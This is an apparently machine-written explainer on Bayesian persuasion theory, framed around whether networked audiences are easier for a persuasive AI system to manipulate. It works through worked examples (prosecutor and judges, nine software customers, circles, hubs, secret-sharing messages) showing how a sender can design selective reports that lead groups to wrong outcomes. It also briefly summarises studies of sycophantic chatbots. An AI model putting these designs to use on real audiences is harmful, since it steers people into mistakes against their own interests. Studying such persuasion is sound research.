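# Are interconnected audiences easier for a persuasive AI system to manipulate? Bayesian persuasion on networks and AI influence campaigns

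## How a sender can persuade people who reason correctly

Bayesian persuasion is a branch of economic theory about how a party with an agenda can sway people who reason correctly, by choosing what information they receive. The name refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model, which has one persuader and one listener. An AI system that argues for a product, a policy or a candidate has many listeners, and they talk to each other. Does their talk help or hinder the system?

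Kerman, Tenev and Zabarnyi (2025) proved in *Persuasion Gains and Losses from Peer Communication* that extra links between listeners sometimes raise the persuader's chance of success, even though we might expect people who compare notes to notice when someone has told them a selective story. Their result builds on the simpler case of a single listener who makes no mistakes and knows exactly what the persuader wants.

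### A prosecutor and a judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She gets a payoff of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, so she convicts when she puts the probability of guilt at one half or more (by assumption, she convicts at exactly one half). The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. In the theory's terms, the prosecutor is the sender, the judge is the receiver, and the defendant's guilt or innocence is the state, which the receiver is unsure about. The judge's initial 30% probability of guilt is the prior, and her probability after reading the prosecutor's report is the posterior.

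The prosecutor cannot invent evidence, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. But he controls the investigation, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. The model represents the investigation as a messaging rule, a fixed plan that sets the probability of sending each message in each state.

An investigation that reveals nothing wins him no convictions, because innocence is likelier than guilt and the judge acquits everyone. One that reveals everything wins him 30%. His best rule lies in between. When the defendant is guilty, the report always reads "guilty". When the defendant is innocent, it reads "guilty" with probability 3/7 and "innocent" with probability 4/7. For 100 defendants that comes to:

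| | Report reads "guilty" | Report reads "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent defendants (70) | 30 | 40 |
| Verdict | 60 convictions | 40 acquittals |

A judge who reads "guilty" computes the probability of guilt as 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. She therefore convicts 60 defendants in 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

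The judge has reasoned correctly. Half of the people she convicts are guilty, which matches the probability she assigned to each of them. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), a survey of the field, describes such beliefs as well calibrated. She would do no better by ignoring the report. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right in 70 cases out of 100. If she follows the report, she correctly convicts 30 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. The investigation therefore doesn't make her more accurate, and it leads her to convict 30 innocent people. A full investigation would have made her right every time.

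The prosecutor can't raise the 3/7 any further. If he raised it to 1/2, the judge's posterior after "guilty" would drop to about 0.46 and she would acquit everybody. Because "guilty" leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, even a little further evidence of her own would make her better off, as Kamenica and Gentzkow point out.

### Posteriors must average to the prior

One constraint binds every sender who faces a correct reasoner. Write μ₀ for the prior, μ for a posterior, and τ(μ) for the probability that the messaging rule produces that posterior. Then

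Σ τ(μ) · μ = μ₀

In the trial, the judge's average belief in guilt after the report is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as before it. If she expected the report to raise her belief to 0.4 on average, she should already be at 0.4. So if one possible message raises her belief, another must lower it. The prosecutor still benefits, because she would acquit at 0.3 anyway and lowering her belief to 0 doesn't change her verdict.

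Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved the converse, that the sender can produce any spread of posteriors that averages to the prior. Under the rule that produces it, the probability of a message in a given state equals the posterior for that state, times the overall frequency of the message, divided by the prior for that state. For the message "guilty" and an innocent defendant, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, which is 3/7.

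That makes it possible to find the best rule by drawing a graph, with the judge's probability of guilt on the horizontal axis and the prosecutor's payoff on the vertical axis. The payoff is 0 below a probability of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. With no investigation, the judge's probability stays at 0.3 and the prosecutor gets 0. A rule with two messages splits the judge's belief into two points on this graph. Since the two beliefs must average to 0.3, the prosecutor's expected payoff is the height, at 0.3, of the straight line between those points. The best rule gives the line that is highest there, which runs from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and has a height of 0.6 at 0.3.

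Repeating the exercise for every possible prior gives a set of best lines that form a roof over the graph. Here the roof's height is twice the prior up to 0.5, and 1 from there on. Economists call this construction concavification, because the roof is the lowest concave curve (one that never bends upwards) that lies nowhere below the payoff. The roof's height at a given prior is the most the sender can get, and the gap between the roof and the payoff is his gain from persuasion. Above 0.5 there is no gap, since the judge convicts without persuasion. Kamenica traces the method to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who developed it in the 1960s for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The worry was that American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the arsenal to the Russians.

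Two features of the trial example hold much more generally. First, when the receiver does what the sender least wants, she is certain it is the right choice. In the trial, every acquitted defendant is innocent. Second, when she does what the sender wants, she is typically indifferent between that choice and another, because a sender who left her more convinced than necessary could have swayed her more often.

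### Commitment

This arithmetic assumes that the judge knows the figure 3/7. In the model, the prosecutor first picks his rule, and the judge sees which one he picked. The investigation then produces a message, and the judge acts. Commitment is the assumption that receivers know the messaging rule and that the sender cannot depart from it. Without commitment, the prosecutor could write what he liked, and he would write "guilty" every time. The judge would expect this, so she would learn nothing from the message and would go back to acquitting everyone.

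Some institutions come close to meeting the commitment assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 Supreme Court ruling that obliges American prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and the registration of clinical trials before the first patient enrols. A school that publishes its grading policy also comes close. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that letting the sender hide some results doesn't change the outcome, provided that whatever he does disclose is verifiable and the receiver knows which tests he ran. Even when the sender can't commit, the model gives an upper bound on how well he can do, at least when receivers reason correctly, because a sender who can commit does at least as well as he would under any weaker arrangement.

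An AI company probably cannot bind itself like this, and research on AI persuaders does not always assume that the sender can. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained language models as senders against other language models as receivers. In their formal set-up, the receiver's choice depends on the message, the prior and its own payoffs, but not on the sender's rule.

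### Selection, lies and pressure

Kamenica defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, which excludes bribes and threats. Unlike the everyday word, it also excludes lying. Whether a report of "guilty" on an innocent defendant is a lie depends on what the word means in that courtroom. If it means "the tests came back incriminating", the report is true, and the judge, who knows how often such tests incriminate the innocent, reads it that way. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie as a message with an accepted meaning that the speaker believes to be false. A true statement that leaves out part of the truth is therefore not a lie, but in Sobel's terms it may still deceive if it leaves the listener further from the truth than some other available message would have.

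In *Bayesian Persuasion?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2022) asked whether the model could help people learn from persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that he thought the bigger problem was getting an AI to tell the truth at all, an assumption the model already makes.

Selection alone can badly mislead a listener, particularly one who does not know the selection rule. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks examples to fit the hypothesis its user has just stated. A user who takes the examples for a fair sample will reach a wrong conclusion despite updating correctly on that assumption. The judge is better placed because she knows how unfair her sample is.

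Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a listener somewhere between the two, who knows that the chatbot may flatter but has to infer how often. Their chatbot stated only true facts and, in a set share of its replies, chose the fact that best supported the user's current opinion. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. Once the share reached 20%, these wary users ended up at least 99% sure of a falsehood significantly more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. Chandra and colleagues compare their chatbot to the prosecutor, but the parallel is loose because the chatbot agrees with whatever the user thinks instead of arguing for a fixed verdict.

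Bayesian persuasion models how information changes beliefs, so it does not cover emotional pressure that works without informing anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of someone who prompts an AI to guilt-trip a person into donating to charity. The guilt may work without telling the donor anything new about the charity. For a similar reason, *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of the evidence on consumers, voters, donors and investors, separates information-based models of persuasion, which include Bayesian persuasion, from preference-based ones.

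Researchers use the word "manipulate" in narrower and broader senses. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, reserve it for influence that deliberately gets around a person's capacity to reason by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common expert usage: influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The prosecutor does not manipulate the judge by either standard, because the judge is fully aware of what the prosecutor is doing. Kerman and colleagues, like many economists, use the word more loosely, for a sender who arranges information so that people take the action he wants even when it is the wrong one for them. "Manipulate" has that broad sense below. Lies, hidden identities and emotional pressure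 are named separately because the theorem about links does not cover them.

### Several receivers and a network

Now suppose three judges hear the case, each cares only about getting her own vote right, and a conviction takes two votes. The critical mass is the number of receivers who must act as the sender wants, which here is two out of three.

The prosecutor might send a public message, one report that all three judges read. They share a prior and see the same report, so they vote the same way, and he wins convictions in 60% of trials, as before. Or he might send private messages, a separate report to each judge that the others do not see. If the defendant is guilty, all three reports still read "guilty". If the defendant is innocent, then with probability 9/14 the prosecutor picks two judges at random and sends them "guilty", while the third gets "innocent"; otherwise all three get "innocent".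 Any one judge then reads "guilty" about an innocent defendant with probability 9/14 × 2/3, which is 3/7 again, so her posterior after a "guilty" report is still 0.5 and she convicts. But the prosecutor's success rate rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14, or 75%. Two votes are enough to convict, so by misleading two judges at a time instead of all three, he can convict innocent defendants in more trials without making a "guilty" report less credible to any judge.

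If the first two judges show each other their reports, they always have the same information and vote alike. When one report is "guilty" and the other "innocent", both judges know the defendant is innocent, because a guilty defendant never gets an "innocent" report. The third judge cannot convict alone, so the prosecutor has to persuade the pair as if they were one person. His highest possible chance of conviction is again 60%, which is 15 percentage points lower than without this single link.

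A spillover is information that reaches a receiver through another receiver and not directly from the sender, as happened with the two judges. In this theory, a network shows who sees whose messages. Kerman and colleagues link two receivers when each sees every message the other gets, and they assume that the sender knows the whole network and can choose a message for each position in it. Messages are private if there are no links and effectively public if every pair is linked. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021), by Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen, Xu and Zabarnyi, describes the same arrangement as a set of channels, one for each person, visible to that person and their neighbours, and suggests social media as a motivation.

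In this model, messages travel only one step, from a receiver to immediate neighbours, but one can represent a message that travels two steps by adding links. The stricter assumption is that a link carries the sender's complete, unaltered message but not what the receiver concluded from it.

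## Nine customers and one software company

Kerman and colleagues illustrate their result with a company that wants nine potential customers to adopt its new software. The software is either good or bad. Each customer initially believes it is good with probability 1/3, and adopts it if she puts that probability at 1/2 or more. Whatever the quality, the company wants at least five adopters (a critical mass of k = 5 out of n = 9), because it expects the software to spread by itself once enough people use it. The company sends each customer a report that reads either "good" or "bad", following a messaging rule that all nine know.

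The sender's value is the highest probability of success that the sender can reach on a given network. For four networks it comes to:

| Network | Links | Density | Success when the software is bad | Sender's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated customers | 0 | 0% | 90% | 14/15 (93%) |
| Four pairs and one single customer | 4 | 11% | 83% | 8/9 (89%) |
| Circle | 9 | 25% | 90% | 14/15 (93%) |
| Everyone linked | 36 | 100% | 50% | 2/3 (67%) |

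Density is the share of possible links that exist. Each network keeps all the links of the one above it and adds more, so customers on the circle see every report they would see in pairs, plus others. The company still does better on the circle, by about 4 percentage points, though this gain is small compared with the fall of almost 27 points when everyone sees everything.

### A budget of 4.5 customers

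If the software is good, the company and its customers want the same thing, so the company sends "good" to all nine and they all adopt. This gives the company success in a third of cases. The rest of its value depends on how often it can get five customers to adopt bad software.

For adopting to be the right choice for a customer, the software must be good in at least half of the cases in which she adopts. Out of 300 cases, the software is good in 100 and bad in 200, so she adopts bad software in at most 100. The company can therefore mislead her in at most half of the cases in which the software is bad. For a general prior probability p that the software is good, this limit is p/(1 − p).

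When the software is bad, the company can mislead each of the nine customers with probability at most 1/2, so it can mislead at most 4.5 customers on average. It gains nothing from fewer than five adopters and nothing extra from more than five. It should therefore mislead either exactly five customers or none, and it can mislead five with probability 4.5/5 = 0.9.

The following rule does this. If the software is good, everyone's report reads "good". If it is bad, then with probability 0.9 the company picks five customers at random and sends them "good", while the other four get "bad". With probability 0.1 all nine get "bad". A given customer reads "good" about bad software with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, so her posterior after "good" is

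(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2

and she adopts. The company's value is 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.9 = 14/15.

The three judges of the previous section fit the same pattern. Each had a limit of 3/7, so their limits add up to 9/7. The prosecutor persuades two judges at a time, and dividing 9/7 by two gives the 9/14 in the prosecutor's rule. *Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) derives the best rule for any number of isolated receivers. It also shows that for a committee of three with the same numbers, private messages help only if the sender coordinates them. If the sender draws each member's message independently, the proposal passes about 58% of the time, slightly less than the 60% that one public message achieves.

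### Why pairs cost the company something

Suppose that customers 1 and 2 show each other their reports, as do 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 8 and 9, while customer 7 talks to nobody. If the company kept its old rule, it would usually fail when its software was bad. As with the two linked judges, a customer who reads "good" would learn the truth from a partner whose report reads "bad". Five customers would adopt the software only if the five "good" reports went to customer 7 and two complete pairs, which is true of only 6 of the 126 possible groups of five. The company's overall chance of success would drop from 93% to about 36%.

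A better rule takes account of the pairs. The members of a pair act alike, so the company misleads both or neither. To mislead exactly five people, it needs customer 7 and two pairs. Customer 7 has the same limit as everyone else, so this can happen in at most half of the cases with bad software, which uses 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 of the budget. After that, the company has to mislead three pairs at a time, or six people, and the remaining 2 is enough to do so with probability 2/6 = 1/3.

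When the software is bad, then, the company misleads five customers with probability 1/2, six with probability 1/3 and nobody with probability 1/6. The average number misled is still 5 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 = 4.5, which is the whole budget, but a third of the time the company misleads a sixth customer whom it does not need. It succeeds with bad software in 5/6 of cases, so its value is 1/3 + 2/3 × 5/6 = 8/9.

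*Persuading communicating voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2021) gives a shortcut to the same figure, which is to treat each group whose members all see each other's messages as a single voter. The four pairs and customer 7 make five voters. Any three of them supply at least five adopters, and no two do, so the company needs three. Dividing its budget of 2.5 voters by three gives 5/6 again.

The number of links is a poor guide to how much they lower the company's value. Kerman and Tenev also consider nine receivers, of whom five are isolated and four are linked to each other in any way, with up to six links. If the software is bad, the company can mislead the five isolated customers with probability 0.4, and the four linked customers plus one isolated customer with probability 0.5. Each customer reaches her limit of 1/2, every misled group has exactly five members, and the value stays at 14/15.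 So six links inside one group can leave the value unchanged, while four links that form pairs lower it by more than 4 percentage points.

### Why a circle gives the freedom back

Five more links (2–3, 4–5, 6–7, 7–8 and 9–1) turn the pairs into a circle, where each customer sees her own report and those of her two neighbours. Kerman and Tenev (2024), in *Pitfalls of Information Spillovers in Persuasion*, describe a reporting rule for this circle. If the software is good, the company sends all nine customers "good". If it is bad, then with probability 0.9 the company picks one of the nine pairs of neighbours uniformly at random, sends that pair "bad" and sends the other seven customers "good". With the remaining probability 0.1, it sends everyone "bad".

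If the two "bad" reports go to customers 3 and 4, customers 2 and 5 see them as well, so four people know that the software is bad. The other five (1, 6, 7, 8 and 9) each see three "good" reports. Each customer is among the misled five in five of the nine possible positions of the "bad" reports, so the company misleads her with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 1/2, the same as when she was isolated. Her posterior is again 1/2 and the value is again 14/15. Three "good" reports persuade her no more than one did before, because the company arranges for her neighbours' reports to agree with hers whenever it wants her to adopt.

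Unlike the members of a pair, neighbours on the circle see overlapping but different sets of reports. Customer 2 sees customer 3's report but customer 1 does not, so customer 2 can know the truth while customer 1 adopts. The company can therefore place the boundary between misled and informed customers anywhere on the circle, and can always mislead exactly five.

This simple rule works only if the company can do without at least three customers, because even a single "bad" report on a circle informs three people. When the company needs all but one or two customers, it must use more complicated messages. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* proves that, even in these cases, the sender does as well as with isolated receivers on any network where nobody sees everything that somebody else sees. So the company would still get 14/15 if each customer on the circle saw the reports of the three nearest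 people on either side, which takes 27 of the 36 possible links.

In a 2021 working paper, Kerman and Tenev first reported that a denser network can help the sender. Their example has four voters, and the sender needs two votes. The prior is again 1/3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 form a line with voter 2 in the middle, and voter 4 is isolated. The full budget of 4 × 1/2 = 2 would be enough to mislead two voters every time, but the sender can't use voter 2's share. She sees everything that voters 1 and 3 see, so anything that could mislead her could also mislead both of them, and their two votes are enough. The remaining 1.5 is enough to mislead two voters in 3/4 of the cases in the bad state, so the value is 5/6.

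Adding a link between voters 3 and 4 puts all four in a line. In the bad state, the sender tosses a coin to choose voter 1 or voter 4, sends "bad" to that voter, and sends "good" to the rest. The chosen voter and their neighbor see the "bad" report, while the other two see only "good". The sender now wins every time, so the new link raises the value from 5/6 to 1.

The 2021 paper also shows that the best rule on a network can look strange. In one example, six receivers stand in a line, the prior is 1/3 and the sender needs four of them. Suppose the sender always sends "good" in the good state. In the bad state, a "bad" message at one end of the line informs two people. Any other placement informs at least three, which leaves too few to mislead. Every misled group therefore includes the two people in the middle. The sender can mislead them at most half of the time in the bad state, so the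 value is 2/3, no better than with a public message.

In Kerman and Tenev's solution, the sender gives all six people the same message in the good state, either "good" or "bad" with equal probability. The words themselves then mean nothing, and receivers look only at whether the messages they see agree. In the bad state, the sender might send "good" to the first three people and "bad" to the last three. The two in the middle see both messages and know the state is bad, while the other four see matching messages and do what the sender wants. The sender also uses two similar patterns that reveal the truth to the people at one end instead. Together, the three patterns raise the value to 5/6, the same as with six isolated receivers.

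### Bounds for every network

The budget argument works for any prior p, any number of receivers n and any critical mass k. Each receiver has a limit of p/(1 − p), so the budget is np/(1 − p). Spending it on k receivers at a time gives success in the bad state with probability np/(k(1 − p)). The bad state itself has probability 1 − p, so the sender's value with isolated receivers is

p + (1 − p) × np/(k(1 − p)) = p(n + k)/k

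This holds if p is below k/(n + k). At or above that threshold, the budget covers k receivers every time and the sender always succeeds. For nine customers and a critical mass of five, the threshold is 5/14, or about 36%, so a prior of 1/3 is slightly below it.

At the other extreme, the sender can ignore the network and send everyone the same message. All receivers then act alike, and the sender misleads them all with probability p/(1 − p), which gives a value of 2p. Kerman and colleagues assume that the critical mass is at least a simple majority and that p is below k/(n + k), and prove that the value on every network lies between these two figures:

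2p ≤ value ≤ p(n + k)/k

The upper bound holds on every network because a receiver's limit does not depend on how many messages she sees. A more direct proof compares any network with the same receivers after all the links are removed. Whatever messaging rule the sender used on the network, it can now send each receiver a bundle of all the messages she would have seen there. She then forms the same beliefs and acts the same way as she would have on the network, so the sender can achieve without links anything it could achieve with them.

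So a sender never does better with a network than with isolated people. The first link between isolated customers can never help the company, and the circle only restores what the company lost with the pairs. More interconnected people can be easier to manipulate, but only compared with people whose existing links already constrain the sender. Customers minimize the company's chances by all linking to each other, as Kerman and colleagues point out, but adding only some of those links may leave them less protected than before.

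The bounds also put a ceiling on how much links can matter. The upper bound divided by the lower one is (n + k)/2k, which depends only on the share of receivers that the sender needs. With a prior of 20% and a large population, the figures are:

| Share the sender needs | Value if everyone is linked | Value if everyone is isolated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 40% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Two thirds | 40% | 50% | 1.25 |
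| Three quarters | 40% | 47% | 1.17 |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 1 |

If the sender needs a simple majority of a large population, the best network for the sender is about one and a half times as good as the worst. If the sender needs everyone, the network makes no difference, because the sender has to mislead all receivers at once.

### Voters who care about the result

A customer cares whether the software she adopts is good, but a voter may care more about which side wins. That would give her a reason to distrust the company's rule for isolated receivers. Suppose the nine customers are voters, five votes pass a proposal, and one voter has read "good". If the proposal is good, all nine vote for it and her vote changes nothing. If it is bad, exactly five vote for it, including her, so her vote is decisive. Her vote therefore matters only when she should vote no, which political economists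 call the swing voter's curse.

*Persuading Sincere and Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2023) shows that the best private rule for isolated receivers fails for this reason when voters think strategically. Among the rules that make it in each voter's interest to follow her own belief, the sender's best one never makes a single vote decisive.

For nine voters, this means the sender must mislead six at a time instead of five. With isolated voters, the budget allows that with probability 4.5/6 = 3/4, and the value falls from 14/15 to 5/6. With four pairs, the sender needs three pairs each time, and voter 7 doesn't help. A limit of 1/2 on each of the four pairs gives a budget of two pairs, so the sender succeeds in the bad state with probability 2/3, and the value is 7/9. On the circle, one "bad" report informs three voters and leaves exactly six to mislead, which brings the value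 back to 5/6. Strategic voters lower the sender's chances, but the sender still gains when the pairs are turned into a circle.

### A company that wants as many converts as possible

The critical mass is essential to all of this. Suppose that the company has no target and simply earns the same amount from each adopter. A customer adopts good software with probability at most 1 and bad software with probability at most p/(1 − p), so her overall chance of adopting is at most

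p + (1 − p) × p/(1 − p) = 2p

The expected number of adopters among n customers is then at most 2pn, which is six in the example. The company can reach this maximum on any network with a single public report that always reads "good" if the software is good and reads "good" half the time if it is bad. The maximum is therefore the same whether the customers are isolated, in pairs, on a circle or all linked to each other.

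*Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) states that when the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, it depends only on how often each receiver ends up with each belief, not on which receivers hold which beliefs at the same time. Timing does matter when the company needs a critical mass, because misleading five customers benefits it only if all five are misled together.

On all four networks in the first table, each customer always adopts good software and adopts bad software half of the time. Like the single judge, she is right exactly as often as if she had ignored the reports, which here is 2/3 of the time. Links change only how often the customers' mistakes coincide. When Kerman and colleagues write that extra links can harm receivers, they mean that the group reaches the wrong outcome more often. That is a loss in a vote, or if a bad product becomes the standard everyone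 has to use. But a customer who cares only about her own purchase is no worse off on the circle than in a pair.

The network makes no difference to a company that wants as many adopters as possible, but only because the customers are identical. Suppose instead there are two customers with a prior of 1/3, and one adopts at a belief of 1/2 while the other needs 2/3. If they are isolated, the company can persuade the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/2, for an average of 7/6 adopters. If they share their reports, the company must choose between a report that persuades only the first customer and a stronger one that persuades both but can be sent less often. The stronger report is better, but it yields only one adopter on average. Here too the link hurts the company, and, as Zabarnyi notes, the company can never do better than it would with private messages.

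## Opinion leaders and closed groups: which new links help the sender

The company regained on the circle what it had lost with the pairs, because nobody on the circle sees everything that someone else sees. In *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, one receiver information-dominates another if she sees every message the other sees, and possibly more.

### Who sees everything that someone else sees

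Suppose customer 1 sees everything that customer 2 sees. The company can mislead customer 2 while customer 1 knows the truth, but it can't tell customer 2 that the software is bad without customer 1 learning it too. In a pair, each customer sees everything the other sees, so the company can't tell one the truth and keep the other misled.

The main theorem of *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* is that these restrictions are the only ones a network imposes. If two networks have the same people, and every dominating pair in the first is also a dominating pair in the second, the sender does at least as well on the first, whatever the prior and whatever anyone's payoffs. If the first has a dominating pair that the second lacks, the sender does strictly better on the second for some prior and some set of payoffs. Isolated people form no dominating pairs, so on any network where nobody dominates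 anybody else, the sender gets its full value, meaning what it would get if everyone were isolated. The theorem also implies, as Kerman and colleagues point out, that new links can't help the sender if they leave every existing dominating pair in place.

Only people with a link between them can dominate each other, so checking a network for domination is simple. The network passes if, for every link, each of the two people has another contact whom the other lacks. It fails if someone has just one contact, because that contact sees the person's messages as well as his own. A street grid passes because neighbours have no contacts in common, and it still passes after losing some links, as long as everyone keeps at least two. Domination depends on how much people's contacts overlap, which the number of links indicates only roughly.

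### Two messages that mean nothing apart

It is easier to see why domination hurts the sender than why nothing else does. On the circle, two neighbours see every report that customer 1 receives, so it is not obvious how the company could tell her anything in private.

The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography. *Games with information constraints* (Galperti and Perego, 2025) proves a similar theorem and gives a very small example. The state is either 0 or 1. The sender tosses a fair coin marked 0 and 1 and sends the result as the first message. The second message repeats that result if the state is 0 and reverses it if the state is 1.

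| | Coin shows 0 | Coin shows 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State is 0 | Messages 0 and 0 | Messages 1 and 1 |
| State is 1 | Messages 0 and 1 | Messages 1 and 0 |

The state is 1 exactly when the two messages differ, so anyone who sees both knows the state. Seeing only one message reveals nothing, because each message is 0 half of the time in either state.

On the circle, the company can use the same trick to send customer 1 a secret digit without her neighbours, customers 2 and 9, learning it. It adds two random digits, the keys, to the secret digit and records 0 if the total is even or 1 if it is odd. It sends this result to customer 1, one key to customer 2 and the other key to customer 9. Customer 1 sees all three messages and can work out the secret. Customer 2 sees the result and her own key but not customer 9's key, so she learns nothing about the secret. Customer 9 likewise lacks customer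 2's key, and customers 3 and 8 each see only one key. The company can do this for all nine customers at once, giving each exactly the information she would have had if she were isolated.

*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* also considers people who watch broadcast channels instead of talking to each other. It proves that the number of channels needed to address everyone privately grows only with the logarithm of the audience's size. By its formula, 23 channels are enough for a million viewers if each viewer watches a different set of eleven.

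This is an unrealistic picture of advertising, since real customers don't decode strings of random digits. The sender can sometimes do without encryption, as the plain "good" and "bad" reports on the circle showed. But Kerman and colleagues say that for some networks they can't write down the best rule directly, and the encryption argument is their only way of showing that the sender can reach its full value. Most of the theorems that follow depend on that argument.

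### A hub with followers

In the simplest network with an opinion leader, one person, the hub, is linked to everyone in a group, and her followers are not linked to each other. The hub dominates every follower. Suppose her group is larger than the critical mass, k.

The sender makes full use of its budget only if it misleads exactly k people at a time. At least one person in the hub's group then knows the truth, and so does the hub, because she sees whatever that person sees. To mislead her, the sender would have to mislead her whole group, which is more people than it needs. Kerman and colleagues prove that the sender loses nothing by not trying to mislead her. It then has n − 1 people it can mislead instead of n, so its value is at most p(n − 1 + k)/k, which is p/k below the full value. If the group has several hubs, each linked to everyone in it, the sender loses at least p/k for each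 hub.

New links can recover the hub's share if someone is outside her group. If there is only one outsider, linking that person to every follower but not to the hub is enough. The outsider becomes a second hub, and neither hub sees the other's messages. Each follower sees both hubs' messages, so she sees something that each hub misses. No one dominates anyone else, and the sender gets its full value.

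The theorem also covers hierarchies, in which the people below the hub fall into two or more subgroups with no links between them. Each subgroup is either a single person or has a hub of its own, and so on down, as in a company where the chief executive sees everything and a department head sees everything in her department. If the hierarchy contains more people than the critical mass, and there are at least as many people outside it as there are levels below the top, some set of added links gives the sender its full value. The proof assigns an outsider to each of these levels and links everyone on the level to that outsider. A department head then doesn't see what her subordinates hear from their outsider, and the chief executive doesn't see what any of the outsiders tell the people below. If any outsiders are left over, the proof adds further links to deal with them.

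Kerman and colleagues extend the result to a hub whose followers form a circle, and to hierarchies with several hubs at the top, where the number of outsiders must exceed both the number of hubs and the number of levels. They also consider a hub who, like a social media influencer, sees none of her followers' messages while they see hers. In this case the sender still falls short of its full value, and adding suitable links restores it.

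A single hub makes little difference to the sender in a large audience. If the prior is 20% and the critical mass is 5,000, one hub with otherwise isolated followers lowers the sender's chance of success by 0.004 percentage points, so winning her back can't raise it by more than that.

### One link among eight people

A small example from Kerman and Tenev (2024) shows a larger effect. The prior is 1/3, and the sender needs to persuade four of eight people. Person 4 is the hub for persons 1, 2, 3 and 5. Person 6 is linked to persons 7 and 8, and no link joins the two groups.

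The hub's group has five members, so the sender doesn't try to persuade her. The other seven people have a limit of 1/2 each, for a total of 3.5. The sender can therefore mislead four people in at most 3.5/4 = 7/8 of the cases in the bad state, and its value is at most 1/3 + 2/3 × 7/8 = 11/12.

One rule that reaches this figure sends everyone "good" in the good state. In the bad state, it does one of three things:

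- With probability 1/2, it misleads persons 6, 7 and 8, together with one follower of the hub chosen at random. The other three followers read "bad", so the hub knows the truth.
- With probability 3/8, it sends "good" to everyone in the hub's group and tells persons 6, 7 and 8 the truth.
- With probability 1/8, it tells everyone the truth.

Now add a link between persons 5 and 6. In the good state the sender again sends everyone "good". In the bad state it tosses a coin between two patterns:

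| | Who gets "bad" | Who learns the truth | Whom the sender misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 6 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Tails | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The sender misleads each person half of the time, which is that person's limit, and misleads four people every time. The sender's value rises from 11/12 to 1.

The link helps the sender because it gives person 5 information. Under this rule, her own report and the hub's are always "good", so without the link she would learn nothing from them. Her belief would stay at the prior of 1/3, and she would never do what the sender wants. With the link, she learns the truth from person 6's report in half of the bad cases, so seeing no warning persuades her in the other half. The hub doesn't see person 6's report, so the sender can inform person 5 and still mislead the hub.

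Person 4 still dominates persons 1, 2 and 3 after the change. This does not reduce the sender's value, because the sender always either misleads all four or informs all four. The absence of domination is therefore sufficient for the sender to get the full value, but not necessary.

With the new link, the group is wrong more often. In the good state, the sender succeeds every time with or without the link, and that is the right outcome for the receivers. Any rise in the sender's value must therefore come from the bad state, where success means the group has made a mistake. The chance of a wrong outcome rises from 7/12 (58%) to 2/3 (67%). Kerman and colleagues show that the same reasoning holds for all their theorems about links that help the sender.

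The hub's own choices also get worse. Under the first rule she is wrong in 3/8 of the bad cases, so she chooses correctly 75% of the time. After the new link she is wrong in half of them and chooses correctly only 67% of the time, no better than if she ignored every report. She loses the useful information she had from her position between four followers, even though the new link is between two other people.

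### Separate groups and closed cliques

An audience can also consist of several groups with no links between them. Kerman and colleagues first consider groups in which a leader is linked to every other member, whether or not those members are linked to each other. Their theorem applies when every group has at least three members, fewer members than the critical mass, and no more than half of the audience. There must also be no combination of groups that adds up to exactly the critical mass. Under these conditions, the sender falls short of its full value, and adding some set of links between the groups restores it.

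The last condition matters because of the leaders. To get its full value, the sender must mislead exactly k people at a time and mislead everyone equally often. A leader learns the truth whenever anyone in her group does, so she is misled as often as her followers only if the sender always misleads either everyone in the group or no one. The sender can't do this while misleading exactly k people, because no set of whole groups has exactly k members.

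Suppose the nine customers form three groups, each with a leader and two followers, and the company needs five adopters as before. When the software is bad, the company does best by misleading two whole groups, or six people, with probability 3/4. Its value is 5/6, or 83%. Now suppose the middle group's leader links to the other two leaders, and each of its followers links to one follower in each of the other groups. Nobody dominates anybody on the resulting network, so these six links raise the company's value to 14/15, or 93%.

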